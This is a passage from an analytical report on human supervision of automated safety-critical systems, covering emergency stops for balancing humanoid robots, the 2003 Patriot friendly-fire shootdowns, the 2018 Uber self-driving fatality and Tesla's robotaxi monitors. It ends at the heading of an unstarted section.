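The Siemens chain gives good reason to believe that a stop command will leave the safety controller within about a tenth of a second, but no evidence that the robot can carry it out. The monitor does cover the robot's body, but it gives only a probability, for one task in a room it has learned. Combining the two would not produce a single failure rate, because the chain is rated in failures per hour and the monitor in errors per posture.

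Designers would also have to decide whether the monitor may delay a stop. Suppose a worker breaks the light beam just as the robot reaches over the conveyor, and the monitor estimates that a stop now would fail. The robot could stop anyway, or it could take another half second to draw its arms back. Sun and colleagues mention that their monitor could discourage premature use of the fallback. That might prevent an accident, but it would also let a learned estimate delay an emergency stop, even though ISO 13850 requires that stop to override every other function. The better choice may depend on whether the worker is two metres away or right beside the robot, and a light curtain gives the same signal in either case. At two metres, knocking an arm on the conveyor is probably better than continuing to move, but if the worker is right beside the robot, a fall could be worse than the delay.

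For now, the external chain is more useful than the monitor because it can keep people farther from the robot. If the robot could fall at full length without reaching anyone, a failed stop would damage only the robot and whatever it was carrying. The monitor becomes important when people want to work closer than that.

### What manufacturers do without a standard

Existing standards do not cover balancing robots. According to the ISO proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the one for service robots does not apply in industry. The new project, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it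 does not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home.

The project was a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO's *Robotics — Part 1*, and has since become a committee draft, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. National bodies comment at this stage, and a wider enquiry and further approval normally follow before publication. A separate second part is planned on installing such robots in a workplace. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that none of five ISO texts meant for humanoid and legged robots had yet been published. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft Chinese government guideline that sets a 2028 target for those standards and includes safety among their subjects.

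Agility Robotics, an American company that helps to write the ISO standard, recalls in *Built for the Real World* that the third generation of its humanoid, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell over when communication with the controller failed. Stopping the machine when a connection breaks is sound practice for a factory arm, but it created a hazard with Digit.

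Agility Robotics moved Digit's safety controller on board the robot and added a controlled stop, which also works if communication fails. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the motors keep their power until the robot can stop without falling. On-site staff received a control pendant so they could intervene. The company still judged these measures insufficient to protect people nearby, and put physical barriers around every Digit it deployed.

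Barriers work even if the balancing software fails, but they take up space and keep the robot away from jobs it might share with people. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says that a warehouse cannot give each of 150 robots its own plexiglass enclosure. Agility designed Digit 5, which it unveiled in September 2026, to work without one. Depending on what its sensors detect, the robot steers clear of people, stops or sits down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as someone comes round a corner.

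Kneeling makes mechanical sense because a robot that is already low has less far to fall. In a stable enough position, it could presumably lose power without toppling, which would make it close to fail-passive. But it has to kneel first, under software control and perhaps while carrying up to 50 pounds (23 kilograms), so its sensors must detect the person early enough for it to finish kneeling. A promotional video can show that the movement is possible, but not how often the robot would fail to detect someone.

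Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that a manager will still be able to stop a Digit 5 with a handheld pendant. If the robot took as long to stop as the G1 at its slowest, a manager who was watching it and needed 1.5 seconds to react would bring it to rest about 2.5 seconds after the first sign of trouble. With hundreds of robots on a site, the manager will usually be watching a different one. Digit 5 is due to ship in 2027, so its detection and kneeling have no safety record yet in customers' warehouses.

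## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: a human veto over automatic fire

A Patriot missile battery, like a walking robot, has no state that is safe in every situation. Holding fire on an enemy missile can kill the people the battery is there to protect, and firing on a friendly aircraft can kill its crew. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed all of them. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, although a person had the authority to stop the shot in both cases.

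### From radar track to launch

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew watch the radar's tracks on screens. The computer classifies each track by comparing its flight path with criteria that engineers programmed. It also uses *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which the battery transmits a coded radio signal and friendly aircraft reply automatically. A missing reply counts as evidence that the track is hostile.

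The computer has a category for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the battery itself. The British inquiry into the first of the two losses, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the criteria for this category were very broad. Engineers had based them on the many types of anti-radiation missile worldwide, rather than on those Iraq was known to have.

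The crew can set the battery to semi-automatic mode, in which it waits for their approval to fire, or to automatic mode, in which it fires unless they object (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). These modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. One of the manufacturer's engineers told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Very few objects at that altitude are friendly. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, returning bombers and drones, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement short of stopping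 it.

When the Army first deployed Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Later upgrades let the system attack short-range ballistic missiles, which leave too little time for a person to direct each step. Crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. According to Hawley, the Army came home overconfident and kept using the mode.

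### A Tornado on its way home

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They checked for an IFF reply, got none, and fired in self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

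The crew had followed their rules of engagement. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence. But the Ministry of Defence lists a long series of failures that left the crew with little chance of recognising the aircraft:

- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply. The cockpit gave no warning of some such faults, so the airmen did not know that they needed to follow the procedure for flying without IFF.
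- The battery could send encrypted IFF signals but had no codes loaded for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure might have silenced that mode too.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider picture of who was flying where.
- The planners who wrote the route back to base had not taken the Patriot batteries' positions into account.

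The inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", meaning that the crew were working apart from their headquarters. It does not give the firing mode, but it describes the crew launching the missile, so a person may well have approved this shot rather than failed to veto it.

The crew had about a minute to decide, which was 30 times as long as the remote supervisor in the warehouse example had and more than enough to press a button. But they could learn little in that time, because the radar classification and the missing IFF reply both indicated a missile, and nobody nearby could tell them otherwise. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, since the computer was likely to reclassify it as its flight path changed. The crew didn't know that, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

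### An F-16 and an F/A-18

Two days later, a US Air Force F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted the aircraft. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, the pilot assumed that the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, which Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says had been tracking the fighter by mistake. The attack killed nobody. Much like the Patriot crew that had shot down the Tornado, the pilot faced what appeared to be a threat to their own life and had no quick way to check it.

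Commanders had meanwhile tried to add a human check by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned the launchers to "ready", which would give people time for a second look.

On 2 April, the radar showed a ballistic missile. According to Hawley, no such missile existed, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer supervising several batteries from a battalion command post, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley believes that the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own radar seeker, which guides it in the last part of its flight, picked up a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.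 CBS News reported at the time that his aircraft came down near Karbala.

The military concluded that operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The investigation's summary, quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, describes a command centre that had to launch an interceptor quickly. In this official account, people chose to fire at the wrong target, whereas in Hawley's nobody chose to fire, and an order meant as a precaution removed the last barrier to a launch. Hawley's account better explains why an order to get ready led straight to firing, but it comes from one well-placed expert writing 14 years later.

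In either version, agreement between two batteries was weaker evidence than it looked, because both used the same kind of radar and software. Interference or a software fault could have caused the same error in both.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who could have aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair and an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The backup driver in Uber's 2018 crash also took much of the blame for failing to stop the car.

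### Two errors in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), the Pentagon's advisory panel, examined Patriot's performance and judged its missile defence a substantial success. None of the nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection did any damage. The panel counted eight successful engagements and one probable success. It also pointed out how unusual the conditions were for a system built to withstand heavy missile attacks:

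| | Coalition flights | Iraqi ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Total during the campaign | about 41,000 | 9 |
| Patriot fired at | 2 | 9 |

Two of the 11 targets Patriot fired at were friendly aircraft, or 18%, even though it shot down only roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The share was high because there were so many more friendly aircraft than incoming missiles. In a war with 400 incoming missiles and the same two errors, only about 0.5% of the targets would have been friendly.

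The rate per flight is rough, because many of those aircraft never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. But it helps explain how crews could trust the system after long experience and still be wrong to trust a particular alarm. When almost everything overhead is friendly, crews need a second source of evidence to confirm an alarm, even if such alarms are nearly always right during a mass attack.

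Some operators apparently had doubts already. The AI Incident Database account quotes Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot battery, describing "spurious targets" that the computer identified as incoming missiles. Riggs compared the situation to a bad science fiction film and said the operators wondered which targets were real.

### Trained to trust the machine

The British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had taught crews to trust the system. The British inquiry added that crews learned to react quickly and fire early, and that their training focused on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board described the way crews operated the system as "largely automatic".

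Hawley traces the problem back to the years after the 1991 war, when, he writes, the Army gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. Training consisted largely of "rote drills", which prepared operators to carry out a procedure but not to question the computer's output. He had warned against relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. After the 2003 losses, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

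Better training would not have removed the limits of operators' attention. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During that minute, operators have to work out what is happening before they can judge whether the computer is right. Laboratory experiments have found that people who supervise reliable automation tend to miss its rare mistakes.

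Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever controls the crew has. That seems right about the F/A-18, if the tactical director did not know or had forgotten what the order would do. It is less convincing as a full explanation of the Tornado shootdown. An expert crew might have wondered why an Iraqi anti-radiation missile was coming from that direction at that speed, but they would still have had no transponder signal, no view of the wider airspace and their own lives at stake. Connecting the battery to headquarters before giving it permission to fire would probably have helped more than another month of training.

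### When there is no time for a veto

The strict limits on time are a good argument for having an automatic mode. Ignoring air resistance and the time its engine burns, a missile launched at 45 degrees over a distance R takes

**T = √(2R / g)**

to land, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 100 kilometres, that is about 143 seconds. The radar needs some of that time to detect the missile and the interceptor needs some to reach it. In 2003, commanders also wanted to hit missiles high up in case they carried chemical weapons, which left even less.

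If ten missiles arrived together, a crew that spent a minute examining each one would finish only two before the rest hit the ground. Hawley accepts that automatic fire is necessary against such an attack, and warns that operators who distrust the system too much can also get people killed by keeping it from firing.

Iraq never fired that many missiles at once. The nine came over about 30 days, and the Tornado wasn't mistaken for a ballistic missile. The need to react quickly to ballistic missiles is a poor reason to set broad criteria for a different threat. The F/A-18 is the harder case, because the Patriot crew believed they faced exactly the kind of missile the automatic mode was meant for. A rule that slowed that shot would also have slowed the shots at the nine real missiles.

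### What changed afterwards

The standby order was the first remedy, and it failed within 11 days. It added a human decision, but an order to make the launchers ready sounded reversible, and it was not clear to the person giving it that in automatic mode it amounted to permission to fire.

After the second loss, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley reports no further Patriot launches or ballistic missiles in that war, so the period provides little evidence of how well the rule worked. The rule could have been disastrous in a missile attack, since approval would often have come too late. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

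The Army later added more oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch. It taught trainees how to question the computer's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their exercises. But according to Hawley, the courses did not become much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no error rates, so it is unclear whether the mistakes became rarer.

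Britain also worked on the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These modest changes look more dependable than asking a Patriot crew to be sceptical. The British inquiry found that a working encrypted reply would have prevented the attack on the Tornado. Such a reply would not have helped on 2 April if, as Hawley says, the battery fired at a target that did not exist. In that case, the Defense Science Board's proposal of safe corridors for returning aircraft might have been more useful, provided that the batteries knew where the corridors were.

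The panel also wanted new software and displays to give operators more control over the system. Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise such a complex system. The two views are compatible if the extra control is exercised early, for instance when an officer narrows the classification criteria for a particular war or limits automatic fire to one kind of threat. They conflict if operators are just given another confirmation button to press in the last minute.

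### Meaningful human control

For about 20 years, the US military required systems such as Patriot to operate under "positive human control". Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the phrase, and that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls was enough to satisfy it.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It has two conditions, neither of which requires a person to approve each shot. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

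In both losses, Patriot did badly on tracking, which means responding to the relevant human reasons. The commanders used it to protect their own side from missiles, but its criteria did not account for the Tornado flying a published route home. On 2 April, the battery responded to the position of a switch and not to the director's reason for changing it.

Whether the tracing condition was met is harder to judge. The people at the consoles had authority over the shots but did not understand the system well enough, and Hawley, who understood the danger, had no authority. The commanders who chose automatic mode come closest to meeting the condition, because they had the power to restrict that mode and could have known the risks. If it is enough that they could have known, the condition was arguably met, even though two aircraft were lost. If they must actually have known, it probably was not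 met.

This theory is more useful than counting the buttons a person can press, because it draws attention to the criteria, the training and the choice of mode. But it sets no limit on how often a system may go wrong before it stops tracking people's reasons. Patriot acted in line with those reasons nine times and failed to do so twice. The theory's two conditions alone cannot settle whether that is enough control, because the answer depends on what would have happened to the people under the nine missiles without Patriot.

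### Rules for the next system

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the directive kept this wording from the earlier version and that the wording is central to the US position at the United Nations. The Arms Control Association complains that neither version explains what level is appropriate.

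Some vagueness about the required level of human judgement is sensible, since a level that suits a slow drone would be useless against a ballistic missile. But the Patriot of 2003 could have passed a test of whether its design allowed for human judgement, because it had a semi-automatic mode, a veto and a way to abort, even though its crews lacked the knowledge to use them well. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that lists Patriot among its examples, argues that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and therefore calls for certification before the military awards a contract. Such certification would probably have exposed the all-or-nothing automatic mode, though not the missing radio equipment.

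The directive is now under revision. In March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that a January Pentagon memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement. But in June, a defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* still cited the directive as policy and said that a human operator had always been in the loop under it. The directive's wording is less strict, since it leaves room for a human on the loop or, arguably, for judgement exercised only before launch.

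On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reports a 90-day deadline, which fell in early September if counted from the memorandum, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a revision that shortened testing or curtailed human judgement. He also asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). Congress may also act. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a committee bill that emphasises human judgement while urging the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

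Governments have moved more slowly at the international level. On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on lethal autonomous weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) quotes the conference chair as saying that the 128 participating states would begin drafting an instrument over the next two years. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The agreement does not settle whether the rules will be binding. The states work by consensus, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains, so any one of them can block the text.

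## The Uber crash of 2018: a human backup for automatic braking

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person supervising the car could have seen the danger through the windscreen, but she was looking down. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, by contrast, were watching their screens but had no way to check what was really in the sky.

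The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. It drove itself on mapped routes while an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat with a working steering wheel and pedals. She was on the loop, which meant her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The figures below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

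| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Herzberg classified as | What the system predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and travelling along the next lane by turns |
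| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; collision recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |
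| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | Vasquez brakes |

The car slowed slightly before the impact, mainly because its route turned right at the next junction. The radar had detected Herzberg in good time, but the software took another 4.4 seconds to predict that the car would hit her.

### Why the car did not brake

The software predicted an object's path from its type and its previous positions. It predicted that a vehicle would follow its lane, and treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but her classification kept changing, so the software never built up the record of positions that would have shown her crossing.

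Uber's software also had no built-in allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Yet Uber knew that people crossed there and elsewhere outside crosswalks. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included motorised dummies stepping into the road.

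Once the system recognised an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber called this delay *action suppression*. It was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the system gave no alert when the delay began.

After that second, the car braked as hard as its braking limits allowed if this could still prevent a collision. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, and Uber left these cases to the operator. The system therefore braked least in the worst emergencies, even though hard braking could still have made the impact less severe.

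Uber limited automatic braking because it feared false alarms. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there can cause a crash. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in 18 months, though the records don't show whether unnecessary braking caused those crashes. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be reasonable in a system still under development. But fear of false alarms is a weak reason not to brake hard after the check, when the system still predicted a collision.

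Removing the suppression alone would not have saved Herzberg. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away, and stopping in that distance would have required a deceleration of between 8 and 9 metres per second squared. Police tests found the car could brake at about 9, but Uber's software allowed only 7 and limited how quickly the braking could build up. A rough calculation suggests that under those limits, even if the car had begun braking at once, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39.

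The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as the Volvo's and the Volvo's brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, but Uber solved both after the crash.

Volvo's standard automatic braking would probably have done better than the experimental system that replaced it. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. In 17 of them, the braking slowed the car enough for her to get clear, and in the other three the impact speed was below 10 mph. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and the car was travelling close to 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to respond to pedestrians. But when Thatcham Research in Britain recreated the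 crash with a real car and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

### One operator instead of two

Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where a camera had recorded her putting a phone before the drive. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The last of these looks began about six seconds before the impact and lasted about five seconds.

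Records from a streaming service show her account playing a television show throughout the drive. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, on which operators noted unusual events, but the tablet recorded no input from her. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She pleaded guilty, so their explanation was never tested at trial. Whether it is true affects how much blame she deserves, but she was not watching the road in either case.

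When Vasquez joined Uber in 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other used a laptop to note the system's mistakes. That autumn the company gave both jobs to the driver, saying that a new tablet had made the notes easier to take. It told the NTSB that the change let it run more cars. Other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, still used two people (Fortune, 2019). A second person could have spotted Herzberg, and might have helped even more by making it awkward for Vasquez to watch television.

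Uber had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the video, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, in less than a year it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and received a reward for her performance.

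A safety engineer would not accept a light curtain that was switched off a third of the time. The industrial grade mentioned earlier for rarely used safety functions allows one failure in 100 demands. An operator who looked away for one second in every 50 would probably struggle to meet it, although many short glances do no harm. Uber treated its operators as the final safeguard but never measured how often they were available.

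### What an attentive operator could have done

Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much farther than the car's forward-facing camera. The camera's video makes the crash look almost unavoidable, because Herzberg emerges from the dark only two seconds before the impact. In a police test, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothes from 194 metres away. The officer knew that someone would be there, but even half that distance would have been enough to avoid the crash.

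The NTSB started its calculation 3.9 seconds before the impact, when the car came out of a curve and Herzberg was stepping into the lane next to the car's. The car was then 74 metres away. The NTSB concluded that a driver who began braking at full force within 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. This limit, like the time-budget inequality, is slightly strict for a braking car.

The table is based on the 1.5-second reaction time from earlier examples and the assumption that the brakes reach full force immediately. The last row shows what actually happened.

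| Operator | Notices the danger | Begins braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 3.9 s before impact | 2.4 s before | Stops about 22 m short |
| Watching, but gives the car one second to react | 3.9 s before | 1.4 s before | Stops a few metres short |
| Looks up at Volvo's warning, had it been active | 2.5 s before | 1.0 s before | Hits Herzberg at about 15 mph |
| Looks up at Uber's alert | 0.2 s before | 1.3 s after | Hits her at 39 mph |
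| Vasquez | About 1 s before | 0.7 s after | Hit her at 39 mph |

The second row matters because Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An ordinary driver who sees someone in the road brakes, but an operator must also judge whether the car is about to brake by itself, and this car gave no sign of what it would do. The operator still had enough time to intervene, but with only about a second to spare.

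Vasquez turned the wheel about a second after looking up and braked 0.7 seconds later. That is close to the reaction time assumed for other drivers, so the delay came before she looked up. Uber's alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late to help. Earlier that evening, she had needed three seconds to take control after an alert that the system was disengaging.

Stopping the car would have carried little risk, unlike stopping a humanoid in mid-step or a missile battery under attack. The car could brake safely on a dry road, and a false alarm would probably have caused nothing worse than a jolt or a dented bumper.

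### The Board's findings and the criminal case

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to guard against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to Uber's poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

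Naming one probable cause overstates how decisive it was. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking would probably have prevented the crash. The investigators called Vasquez's prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Uber should have expected that some operator would eventually stop watching, even if it could not know which one.

The Board's task is to prevent accidents, not to decide who is legally at fault. That decision fell to prosecutors, who declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the law journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which also notes that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

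In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday quotes the prosecutor as saying she "had one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had failed to take precautions and that a crash had been only a matter of time without a second employee in the car. Both were largely right, because watching the road was her job and Uber had arranged that job in a way that made failure likely.

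### The moral crumple zone

People in Vasquez's position can become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation. People hold the nearest operator responsible for something the operator had only limited control over.

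Elish's main examples are the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, the instruments did not show how much cooling water was in a vital part of the system. The operators shut off pumps they should have left running, and newspapers blamed human error. A counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators largely escaped blame, partly because they could not have known about the malfunction and partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer.

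The Uber crash became public immediately, and the early reaction followed the pattern Elish describes. Within days, Tempe's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of charges against the driver. A preliminary report described the software failures two months after the crash.

But Elish's definition requires limited control, and Vasquez had a good deal of control, with a clear view, working brakes and enough time. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" fits better, at least in Hawley's account, because that officer probably did not realise that the order would fire a missile. Elish was writing before the final report, when it was less clear what Vasquez had been looking at. Complacency may explain why watching a show felt safe after 73 uneventful trips, but the show played for the whole drive, which is hard to see as a momentary lapse.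 If the lawyers' account is true, she was less at fault, though she still shouldn't have been reading messages.

The idea fits her punishment better than her conduct. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges, even though other people had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, limited Uber's own and removed the second operator. Elish draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", the difficulty of holding any one person responsible when many people contributed to a failure. It is much easier for a jury to understand a driver looking at a phone than to pick out the one engineer or manager whose decision amounted to a crime, and there may not have been one.

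Blaming the operator also does little to prevent another crash if the design stays the same. Uber had already dismissed nine people for using their phones, but Vasquez still had a phone in front of her.

### Supervision in the car since 2018

Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 mph. A new camera system tracked the driver's gaze, and if the driver looked away for several seconds, it sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor. In Tempe, a chime after three seconds would probably have given Vasquez just enough time to stop, but with a chime after four seconds, the car would still have hit Herzberg at around 30 mph.

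The software changes mattered more because they didn't depend on anyone's attention. Uber ended action suppression, allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the force of a crash, and kept Volvo's automatic braking active. The software also kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

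Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, gave its supervisors less control than Vasquez had. According to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*, it opened in June 2025 with about ten cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. Electrek reports that these monitors kept a finger ready on a button that would stop the car. Torque News recounts that observers assumed this was the door-release button with a new function. The touchscreen also had a "Stop in Lane" button. Teslarati describes the first intervention caught on video, in which a monitor used this button when a delivery truck was parking just ahead.

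Resting a finger on a button let the monitor react faster, but only to stop the car. In that first intervention, the truck kept reversing towards the stationary robotaxi, and a human driver would probably have backed out of its way. To drive the car, a monitor had to get out and move to the driver's seat, sometimes in the middle of the road, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxi Rollout Is About Looking Good And Little Else*. Electrek considered the added risk small on slow city streets. When Tesla began motorway trips in September 2025, it moved the monitors to the driver's seat.

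Tesla then began to remove its safety monitors. Awan (2026), in *Tesla starts robotaxi rides without a safety monitor in Austin*, reported the first public rides without one in January. By August the whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. The evidence, which covers only Austin, came from a website that tracks the cars, according to *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家.

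On 3 September 2026, Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, began carrying passengers there. The next day, the US road safety regulator said it was evaluating the launch, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026). The cars were still carrying passengers without a driver in December, when Pappas (2026) described how hard it was to keep them clean with nobody watching, in *Musk Says Passengers Do 'Unspeakable Things' In Tesla Cybercabs*.

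Passengers do have a Stop button, between the ceiling lights. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* says that pressing it requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support staff. The button is meant for emergencies, but unlike the emergency stop on a factory robot, it presumably relies on the car's driving software to find a place to stop. If that software failed to recognise a pedestrian ahead, a passenger who saw the pedestrian would have no brake pedal to press.

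## Cruise in 2023 and Apollo Go in 2026: fallback manoeuvres fixed in advance

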